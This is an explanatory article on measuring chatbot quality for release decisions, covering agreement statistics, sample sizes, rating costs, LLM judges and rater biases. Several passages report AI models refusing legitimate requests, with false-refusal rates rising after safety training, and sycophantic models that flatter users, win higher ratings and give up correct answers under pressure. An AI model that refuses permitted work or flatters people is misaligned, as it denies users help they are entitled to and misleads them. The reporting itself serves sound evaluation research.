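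A model that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero, so the rate needs to be reported with some measure of refusals. On Meta's scale, a safe but unhelpful answer gets a 3. Enough of these answers will lower the average rating without changing the violation rate. That happened to Falcon, a rival model whose replies were often only a sentence or two long. It had about the same violation rate as one of the Llama 2-Chat models but a much lower average rating.

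Meta also measured false refusals, in which a model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. It didn't count cases where the model said it couldn't do something that was beyond its abilities, such as joining a video call. Using a classifier, a program trained to recognise refusals, Meta found a rate of about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Both rates rose as Meta added safety examples to the training data.

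In HelpSteer3, raters ticked a box if an answer contained an unwarranted refusal, and this counted against its correctness. A justified refusal could still get full marks for helpfulness if it gave useful context and explained the reason.

### How to measure agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same item the same score, usually corrected for chance. The correction matters most for safety, where nearly every answer may be fine. Suppose two raters each check 1,000 answers for violations:

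| | Rater B flags it | Rater B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A passes it | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 answers, or 98%. But two people who each flagged 20 answers at random would also agree on nearly everything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater flags 2% and passes 98%, so *p*ₑ = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

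Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, *p*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of answers that the raters flag. Here *q* is 0.02, so *p*ₑ is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), or about 0.98. As violations become rarer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0.

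Both calculations are correct, but AC1 alone would not show that each rater missed half of the answers the other flagged. This is a problem for a team that wants to find and fix the bad answers. It matters less to a team that only wants the violation rate, since each rater puts it at 2%.

### Agreement in the Llama 2 and HelpSteer ratings

Meta's helpfulness evaluation used about 4,000 prompts, with three raters comparing each pair of answers. Meta measured agreement between raters with AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales that counts close ratings as partial agreement. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lowest when the two models performed similarly, as when the largest Llama 2-Chat model was compared with ChatGPT and won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. An earlier trial with five raters per pair produced similar agreement and the same results.

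Even careful raters can show low agreement of this kind, because there is no correct choice when two answers are equally good. A developer testing a small update should also expect low agreement, and will need many comparisons to find a real difference.

Meta's raters agreed much more on safety, with scores from 0.70 to 0.95 and an average of 0.92 for the Llama 2-Chat models. Agreement was lower for models with many violations, such as Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues reasonably point out that people usually agree less on subjective questions like helpfulness. But the worked example suggests that part of the gap comes from how agreement is calculated, since this family of statistics gives high values when almost every answer falls into one category. A score of 0.92 could still hide considerable disagreement about which answers were unsafe.

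For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA measured agreement between raters with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest scores for each answer. It reached 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the answers on which raters still differed widely. NVIDIA had by then discarded about half of all the ratings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from clearer guidelines.

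Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, increased measured agreement between raters just by discarding some of the ratings. Their raters compared the same pairs of answers on a scale from −3 to +3, and kappa for the raw choices was 0.489. They then kept the three closest choices for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's headline figure of 0.89 was also calculated after filtering.

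Filtering makes sense for training data, because a model learns little from contradictory examples, but it is a bad idea at a preference gate. One pair in HelpSteer2-Preference that failed the filter had scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. If that pair had compared a candidate with an incumbent, the scores would have shown that users may be sharply divided over the change, which the team should know. A team that reports agreement should give the figure from before it removed anything.

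### Why agreement doesn't prove validity

Raters can agree because they share a good understanding of quality, or because someone has taught them the same arbitrary rules. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested this by forming six two-person research groups and asking them to rate chatbot replies. The groups started from the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and each wrote its own guidelines.

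Two of the groups, each a pair of raters, followed the full procedure. The partners rated 50 replies separately, discussed their differences for half an hour, and rated the same replies again in a new order. Both pairs repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, then moved on to a new set. But each pair had set its own precedents for the hard cases, and agreement between people in different pairs stayed lower than agreement within each pair, though the gap was smaller for appropriateness.

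The other four groups discussed their ratings but then always rated new replies. None reached 0.7, and the groups also diverged from one another. The experiment is small, and people who rate the same 50 replies repeatedly may remember what they decided. Still, its results fit those of SummEval, in which crowdworkers agreed well with each other but hardly at all with experts.

Training may explain why raters from NVIDIA's two suppliers judged answers differently in HelpSteer3. Scale AI's raters most often called one answer "better", while Translated's gave more hedged judgements that tended to average out near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to make stronger judgements. The cause is uncertain because the two groups also worked on different prompts, and Translated's may have been easier. A developer that changes suppliers between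 releases could mistake a difference in rater training for a difference between models.

Agreement between raters also can't reveal a flaw in the comparison itself. Meta at first gave ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat the same standing instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest. When Meta removed them from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. Raters could have agreed perfectly both times without noticing the change.

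### Absolute scores or pairwise choices?

NVIDIA's raters first scored both answers and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. This is partly because someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 will naturally choose the first. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Pairwise choices can therefore pick up differences that a five-point scale misses, which is useful because the difference between a candidate model and the incumbent is often small.

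Developers disagree about whether raters should be able to declare a tie. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, and Meta's evaluation scale had a midpoint. NVIDIA didn't allow ties because it wanted raters to look harder for differences, but averaging the raters' scores still produced them. If two raters slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs ended up with a score of zero.

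Absolute scores can leave little room for a better model to score higher. In HelpSteer2, for example, the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. Pairwise choices also become harder as models improve. As Meta trained successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, its raters increasingly described the better answer as only negligibly better, or said they were unsure.

Absolute scores let a team compare a candidate with models it tested months ago, as long as the guidelines and raters haven't changed. The winner of a pairwise comparison may still be a bad answer, so NVIDIA let its raters say that neither response was valid.

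Safety is hard to judge without an absolute score, because the better of two answers can still be unsafe. If both models recommend an overdose of paracetamol, the one that recommends the smaller overdose is still giving dangerous advice. When Meta evaluated Llama 2, it used pairwise choices for helpfulness and absolute scores for safety. When it collected safety comparisons for training, it also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of those comparisons.

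## How many ratings does a release decision need, and what do they cost?

A win rate comes from a limited number of prompts and raters, so a repeat of the test with different ones would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures this chance variation. For *n* independent comparisons without ties and a win rate of *w*, it is

SE = √(*w*(1 − *w*) / *n*)

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate will contain the true win rate in about 95% of tests. With 1,000 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the interval extends about 3 points each way. A candidate that wins 52% of 1,000 comparisons could plausibly have a true win rate anywhere from 49% to 55%, so it might be slightly worse than the incumbent. Halving the interval takes four times as many comparisons.

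### Planning the number of comparisons

A team can work out how many comparisons it needs before it hires any raters. It first picks the smallest difference it wants to detect. It then usually accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, between two equally good models (a two-sided 5% test), and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). The number is then roughly

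*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² ≈ 1.96 / *d*²

where *d* is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. (The second 1.96 is a coincidence.)

Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. A developer that updates its model every few months will often be looking for small differences, which cost more to detect because they require more ratings.

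The median academic sample in the survey by Mei and colleagues was 170 items. If those were pairwise comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 7.5 points either way. A study of that size has about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. The true rate would have to be about 61% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Large differences need far fewer ratings. Even if xAI's 64.78% preference for Grok 4.1 came from 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 55% to 74%. A team that tests many variants and submits the highest scorer should have that variant rated again on new prompts, because part of its lead is probably luck.

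### Why three ratings of one prompt count for less than three

The formulas above assume that every comparison is independent. Teams often ask three people to rate the same pair of answers, and if the candidate's answer is bad, all three will probably mark it down. The second and third ratings help average out differences between raters, but they give no information about how the candidate does on other prompts.

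Statisticians handle this with a design effect, the factor by which the clustering of ratings inflates the variance. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, uses the standard formula:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of ratings in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings from the same cluster. With three raters per prompt and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.8. So 3,000 ratings of 1,000 prompts are as informative as about 1,670 independent ratings. The 95% interval is ±2.4 points, compared with the ±1.8 points that the simple formula gives for 3,000 ratings.

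The assumed value of 0.4 is realistic. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creativity in drawing, uses a correlation of 0.39 between two people's ratings of the same picture, a figure taken from a collection of 11,075 drawings. For chat answers, NVIDIA's raw preference ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference had a weighted kappa, a similar measure, of 0.489.

Prompts can form clusters too. The medical study had 48 items for each of its ten questions, and a correlation of only 0.05 within clusters that large would produce a design effect of about 3.4. A release test that contains fifty rewordings of the same refund question has a much smaller effective sample size than its prompt count.

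### More prompts or more raters per prompt?

If the team only wants an average win rate, it learns most by giving each rater a new prompt. The table shows four ways to allocate 3,000 ratings, again assuming a within-prompt correlation of 0.4.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Equivalent independent ratings | 95% interval near a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,670 | ±2.4 points |
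| 300 | 10 | 650 | ±3.8 points |
| 30 | 100 | 74 | ±11.4 points |

Adding raters without adding prompts soon stops helping. However many raters there are, 1,000 prompts would never give a more precise result than 2,500 independent ratings.

Several recent papers recommend more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that on every dataset they tried, 1,000 total ratings could be enough for at least one metric. The best design almost always had more than ten raters per item.

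The disagreement is mostly about what the test measures. In these simulations, each model labels items much as a person would. The researchers corrupt some of one model's labels, then test whether a metric can tell the two models apart. Some metrics compare the whole spread of human opinion on each item, which takes many raters to measure. Pandita and his co-authors say the best balance between items and raters depends on the metric. A win rate is a simple average, so a preference gate should generally favour more prompts. It is still worth giving a few hundred prompts to several raters each, because a team can't measure agreement, or find answers that divide people, with only one rating per prompt.

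The same person usually rates many prompts, which creates another kind of clustering. A pairwise comparison cancels out a rater's general harshness, but someone who dislikes long answers will repeatedly mark down a wordy candidate. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with simulations that either tracked each rater across items or ignored who gave which rating. With 5,000 safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the *p*-value for accuracy (the chance of seeing so large a difference between equally good models) was 0.019 when they ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when they tracked them. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, tracking raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

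Even a small correlation between ratings by the same person can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each person rates many comparisons. If ten people rate 300 comparisons each, and any two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.02, the design effect is about 7, so the 3,000 ratings are as informative as about 430 independent ones. If a hundred people rate 30 each, the equivalent is about 1,900.

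### How ties change the headline

Against ChatGPT, Meta's largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, so its win rate is between 36% and 67.5%, depending on how one counts ties. A 50% win rate naturally means the two models are equal only if one counts each tie as half a win, which gives Llama 2-Chat 51.8%, or leaves ties out, which gives it 52.6%. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, count a tie as half a win, which is a common convention.

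The standard error changes as well. When ties count as half, individual results vary less, and the formula becomes

SE = √((*W* + *T*/4 − *w*²) / *n*)

where *W* and *T* are the shares of wins and ties, and *w* is *W* + *T*/2. If Meta's 4,000 or so prompts count as independent comparisons, the interval around 51.8% is 1.3 points each way. Leaving out the ties gives a higher win rate, 52.6%, but also a wider interval, 1.9 points each way, because only about 2,740 comparisons remain. Llama 2-Chat is narrowly ahead in both cases, and the strength of the evidence is almost identical.

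A team that wants 780 decided comparisons will need to pay for about 1,140 if its raters give ties as often as Meta's did.

### Bradley–Terry scores and the Elo-style scale

A win rate is all a team needs to compare one candidate with one incumbent. To place a candidate among many models, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a score, *r*, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

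P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

Software finds the scores that best fit the observed wins and losses. Multiplying these scores by about 174 converts them to points on an Elo-style scale like LMArena's. The scale's starting point is arbitrary, so only the gaps between models are meaningful.

If two models are 20 points apart on a leaderboard, the higher-rated one should win about 53% of direct comparisons. It would take about 2,400 comparisons to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between them. With 1,000 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the confidence interval extends about 22 points each way, so a lead of a few points may be only noise.

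The model also assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. Real raters might prefer A to B for its brevity and B to C for its accuracy, yet prefer C to A for its tone. A direct comparison with the incumbent avoids this problem, which remains if you subtract one leaderboard score from another.

Ranking models takes fewer raters than scoring them precisely. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, compared five systems and found that about 200 raters were enough for a ranking that closely matched the final one. The 95% intervals around the scores were still 17.4 points wide on average, so the study advises caution about small gaps between neighbouring systems, and release decisions often depend on such gaps.

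### The price of one release test

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives approximate ranges from earlier studies. Human evaluation costs $1,000 or more per 1,000 items and takes days, while an LLM judge costs $10 to $50 per 1,000 and takes hours. In *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 judgements by GPT-4 cost about $4,000, or $40 per 1,000, which is within the range for LLM judges.

A dollar per rating is a low price for careful work. If a rater takes five minutes to read two answers and choose between them, that rate comes to $12 an hour before the supplier takes its share. Raters who check facts or write explanations, as NVIDIA's did, will cost more.

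Specialists cost even more. The business experts in the EuroExec study averaged over an hour and a half per model answer, although that includes writing the questions. The table uses a much shorter task of 15 minutes per comparison, which costs $25 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour.

| | To detect a true 55% win rate | To detect a true 52% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent comparisons needed | 780 | 4,900 |
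| General raters, one per prompt, at $1 | $780 | $4,900 |
| General raters, three per prompt, at $1 | $1,400 | $8,800 |
| Specialists, one per prompt, at $25 | $19,500 | $122,500 |
| LLM judge at 1 to 5 cents | $8–39 | $49–245 |

The three-rater row includes the design effect of 1.8, so it gives the same precision as the row above it. None of the rows includes the cost of recruiting and training raters, writing guidelines or the staff time to run the test. Each failed candidate also adds the cost of another round.

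At these prices, ordinary raters are cheap for a company that spends heavily on training models, and the days of waiting may matter more than the cost. Specialist ratings are a serious expense, particularly when the company needs to detect small differences between models. Asking live users costs less in fees, but Zhou and colleagues point out that frequent requests for feedback can make the product worse for them.

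### Correcting an LLM judge with human ratings

An LLM judge can score 10,000 comparisons for a few hundred dollars at most, which gives a confidence interval of only 1 point each way. But if the judge's bias adds 2 points to the candidate's win rate, the test will nearly always show a difference between two models that people like equally. Collecting more judgements doesn't fix this, because it narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

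Good agreement with people doesn't remove this risk. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a judge that answered yes-or-no questions and agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives in about 37% of tests, against a target of 5%. For most measures of agreement on Likert scores, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call "almost perfect". Arawjo advises never running a significance test on raw judge scores.

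A team can correct the judge by having people rate a random sample of the same items. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set out the basic method, known as prediction-powered inference:

estimated win rate = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the human-rated items

For example, an LLM judge compares answers to 10,000 prompts and gives the candidate a win rate of 58%. People rate the answers to a random 1,000 of those prompts. On that sample, the candidate wins 52% according to the people and 57% according to the judge. The judge overstated the win rate by 5 points on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 prompts is 58 − 5, or 53%.

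One can also start from the human result. The judge gave the candidate 57% on the sample but 58% overall, so the sample seems to have been slightly unfavourable to the candidate, and the method raises the human figure of 52% by 1 point. A weak judge doesn't deserve that much trust. The better version multiplies the adjustment by a weight, α:

estimated win rate = human mean + α × (judge's mean over all items − judge's mean on the human-rated items)

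The best weight is the covariance between the human and judge scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores. With a weight of α = 0.5, the estimate in the example would be 52.5%.

The weight matters because the basic method can be worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge's scores vary as much as the human scores, subtracting them adds noise whenever the correlation between the two is below 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge's estimate has lower variance than human-only evaluation only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true score.

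With the best weight and a very large number of judged items, the variance falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its human-only value, where *ρ* is now the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. The team can get the same precision with *ρ*² fewer human ratings, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of them. When the number of judged items, *N*, is limited, Arawjo gives the effective number of human ratings as

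*n*_eff = *n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

In the example, with a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 human ratings would be worth about 1,290.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same reasoning to plan a study. If *ρ*² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 items judged by an LLM can replace 200 human ratings. With 400 judged items, the study needs 100 human ratings, and it needs at least 60 however many items the LLM judges. But assuming a *ρ*² of 0.7 is very optimistic for preferences between chatbots.

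### How much the combination saves in practice

Zhou and colleagues tested the weighted method on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public site now called LMArena, and on MT Bench, a smaller set of human comparisons. They averaged the savings over model pairs with at least 100 human ratings.

| Judge | Human ratings saved, Chatbot Arena | Human ratings saved, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
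| Skywork-8B, a small model trained to predict preferences | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B after further training on votes about other models | 24.8% | 12.6% |

A saving of 12.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In a close test without ties, a judge would reach that correlation if it chose the same winner as the human rater about two-thirds of the time.

A simpler method can save about as much. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted the comparisons into ten bins by the judge's score, took a proportional random sample from each bin for people to rate, and averaged the human ratings, weighted by bin size. The judge affects only which items people see, so its bias can't enter the estimate. For the same number of human ratings, the method reduced the average squared error by 7% to 14% on Chatbot Arena, 18% to 29% on AlpacaFarm (another preference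 dataset) and 30% to 38% on HelpSteer3, depending on which of two judges they used.

Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible linear correction from the complete human ratings. Once the bins were in place, even that correction reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 3.5% on the preference data. Corrections they estimated from the sample didn't help on average.

Proportional sampling is a safer default than sending people mainly the items on which the judge is weak. Kim calculates that targeting those items could reduce the number of human ratings by up to 12.9% when the judge is very good at one kind of task and poor at another, but by barely 2% when the gap is moderate. Liu and colleagues tried a related approach, which gave more human ratings to bins where the judge seemed uncertain. On a test of whether 19 systems' answers matched their cited sources, the change in squared error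 ranged from a 49.5% drop to a 71.7% rise. The worst result came from a judge that was nearly certain about its top bin, although people accepted only 77% of those answers.

### When the judge adds little

Disagreement between people limits how many human ratings any judge can save. If two raters of the same prompt correlate at 0.4, even a judge that exactly predicted the average human opinion on every prompt would have a squared correlation of only 0.4 with a single rating, so it could save at most 40% of the ratings. Averaging three raters per prompt raises this limit to 67%. This may partly explain the larger gains on HelpSteer3, where each published preference combines several people's choices.

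A strong candidate can also be hard for a model to judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of the judge's scores can more than double the effective number of human ratings. Their proof doesn't strictly cover a close pairwise test, where the model's score is its win rate of about 50% and almost any judge agrees with people more often than that. But on MT Bench, the best possible gain from using GPT-4 as the judge was also less than double.

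Arawjo recommends using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least about 0.4, which makes each human rating as informative as roughly 1.5 ratings without the judge, and dropping it if *ρ*² is below 0.2. By that rule, none of the off-the-shelf judges that Zhou and colleagues tested would be worth using. The rule seems too strict for expensive ratings, where saving 12% could be worth thousands of dollars, but it is about right for cheap ones.

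The test that needs 4,900 human comparisons would need about 4,430 if the team also had an LLM judge score 20,000 comparisons and *ρ*² were 0.122, as it was for GPT-4. The team would save about $465 on general raters but spend $200 to $1,000 on the judge, or twice that if the judge saw each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. With specialists at $25 a comparison, the team would save more than $11,000 on raters.

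For this method, Arawjo advises at least 30 human ratings for each model or condition, chosen at random. The team also has to tune the judge's instructions on separate data, because tuning them on the human-rated items would make the judge look more accurate than it is. A good result for one release doesn't justify phasing out human ratings for the next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that reliable rankings require continued human sampling unless the judge is perfect.

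## What do human raters systematically get wrong?

The confidence interval around a win rate covers random error, such as a rater's lapse of attention or an unlucky batch of prompts. Random errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate. A bias pushes most raters in the same direction, so hiring more raters doesn't reduce it.

For DICES, a 2023 dataset, 112 crowdworkers each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and their ratings show how well random error averages out. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found that a typical rater's scores correlated with the whole panel's average at 0.51, while the average of three random raters correlated with it at 0.72. When the researchers split the panel into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.95. This agreement can't rule out a bias that ran through the whole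 panel, because both halves would share it.

When raters are biased, collecting more ratings only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong win rate, as it does with a biased LLM judge. A large test is therefore more likely than a small one to show a statistically significant difference where none exists.

### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what an overall quality score leaves out. The experiment used 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt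 said.

A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Raters may have forgiven these errors or not noticed them. Unreliable error marks would also shrink the estimated effect, and people agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on Gwet's AC1) than about refusals (0.94).

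A second experiment, with 1,500 answers, tested whether style affects what people notice. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. They checked 300 of the answers themselves, about 60 per style, to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

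| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, although nearly a quarter contained an error. The researchers found errors in these answers eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did, compared with less than twice as often in cautious answers.

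Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. That is very little time to look up the claims in two answers and check for six other kinds of error.

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. The hidden instructions changed the style directly, and cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, so the link with assertiveness probably isn't only because good answers tend to sound confident. Refusals explain some of the low scores, since the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

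One fault in an answer also affects how raters judge it for other faults. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though pairing an answer with the wrong prompt doesn't make its facts false.

These experiments used models from 2023, and current ones probably make fewer errors that a quick search would catch. The researchers served as the experts, knew what they were testing, and concede that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. With about 60 answers per style, it is uncertain whether the authoritative answers contained twice as many errors as the cautious ones. The finding that crowdworkers missed many errors is harder to explain away.

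*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) also found a gap between detailed checks and overall impressions. When participants went sentence by sentence, they agreed with a human annotator and an AI about equally often. When they were asked about the work as a whole, 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% preferred the human's. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure.

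The natural remedy is to remove factual accuracy from the overall score and give other people enough time to check it against sources. Showing them each claim separately, in plain wording, should help by removing any confident tone that could reassure them. But checking claims one by one won't reveal omissions or misleading conclusions drawn from true statements. An option that takes less work is to have raters look for errors before they give an overall score. In the 2023 experiment, this made their scores reflect the errors they marked more closely, but it can't help with errors they miss.

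### Length and formatting

People often choose longer and more neatly formatted answers. The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment scored longer texts higher, up to the point where the texts began to repeat themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 human comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models, which predict people's preferences. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Neither result proves bias, because a longer or better organised answer may also be more useful.

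To separate style from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping them otherwise as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs for every feature. On average, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People did seem to prefer lists, since reward models strongly favoured them and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs.

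Padding alone doesn't seem to impress raters much. They may favour long answers in ordinary comparisons mainly because long answers tend to contain more information.

LLM judges are generally more susceptible to formatting than people are. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five LLM judges chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. With so few human judgements, the 57% could easily reflect no real preference. Length can sway LLM judges too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with people about long answers. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one. Replacing human raters with an LLM judge could therefore increase the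 bias towards formatting and length.

Statisticians can instead adjust the human result with a regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* + *βx*

Here *p* is the probability that the candidate wins a comparison, and *x* is how much longer its answer is than the incumbent's, in hundreds of words. *β* is the effect of length, and *θ* is the candidate's advantage when the two answers are equally long. Software estimates *β* by comparing prompts, and *β* is positive if the candidate wins more often on those where its answer is much longer. A team can add similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

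Suppose the candidate wins 56% of comparisons, its answers are 100 words longer on average, and *β* is 0.2. A win rate of 56% corresponds to 0.24 on the left-hand side of the equation. Subtracting 0.2 for the extra length leaves 0.04, or a win rate of about 51%, so the adjustment removes nearly all of the candidate's lead.

The adjustment may have removed real quality, because the regression doesn't separate the reasons longer answers win. In the example of the traveller with the cancelled train, if the candidate adds the deadline for claims, raters may prefer its answer because the deadline is useful. The regression attributes the win to the extra words, and the adjustment then subtracts it. A model that improved by becoming more thorough would get little credit for it.

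The adjustment is also less reliable when the candidate's answers are nearly always longer. Few pairs then have equal length, so *θ* depends heavily on the assumption that every extra 100 words has the same effect. That assumption is doubtful if people like longer answers only until the answers become repetitive.

A team could get a fairer estimate of *β* from pairs in which a rewrite has changed the length but not the content. Such rewrites are hard to produce because a language model often changes other things too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer twice, once to add the feature being studied and once to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. A simpler safeguard is to report the raw and adjusted win rates together. If the candidate wins only before the adjustment, someone should read a sample of the longer answers to see whether the extra words are useful.

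### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test whether people rate sycophantic answers higher. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

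Participants rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the models that gave them more. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a rating form that asked about objectivity might not have detected the flattery.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read workplace or personal conflicts and rated replies at five levels, from critical to effusive. They trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies more than critical ones and rated them as more competent, but both ratings fell once the replies became flattering. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except in conflicts over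 personal relationships, where it rose again for the most effusive replies.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their hidden instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for an extremely flattering version.

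People liked the accurate version least. They rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the default version, and their trust at 3.73 and 4.26. Ratings for the extremely flattering version didn't differ significantly from those for the default. If the default version were the model already in use, a release test based on user preferences would probably reject the accurate version. It could also approve the extremely flattering version, which abandons nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

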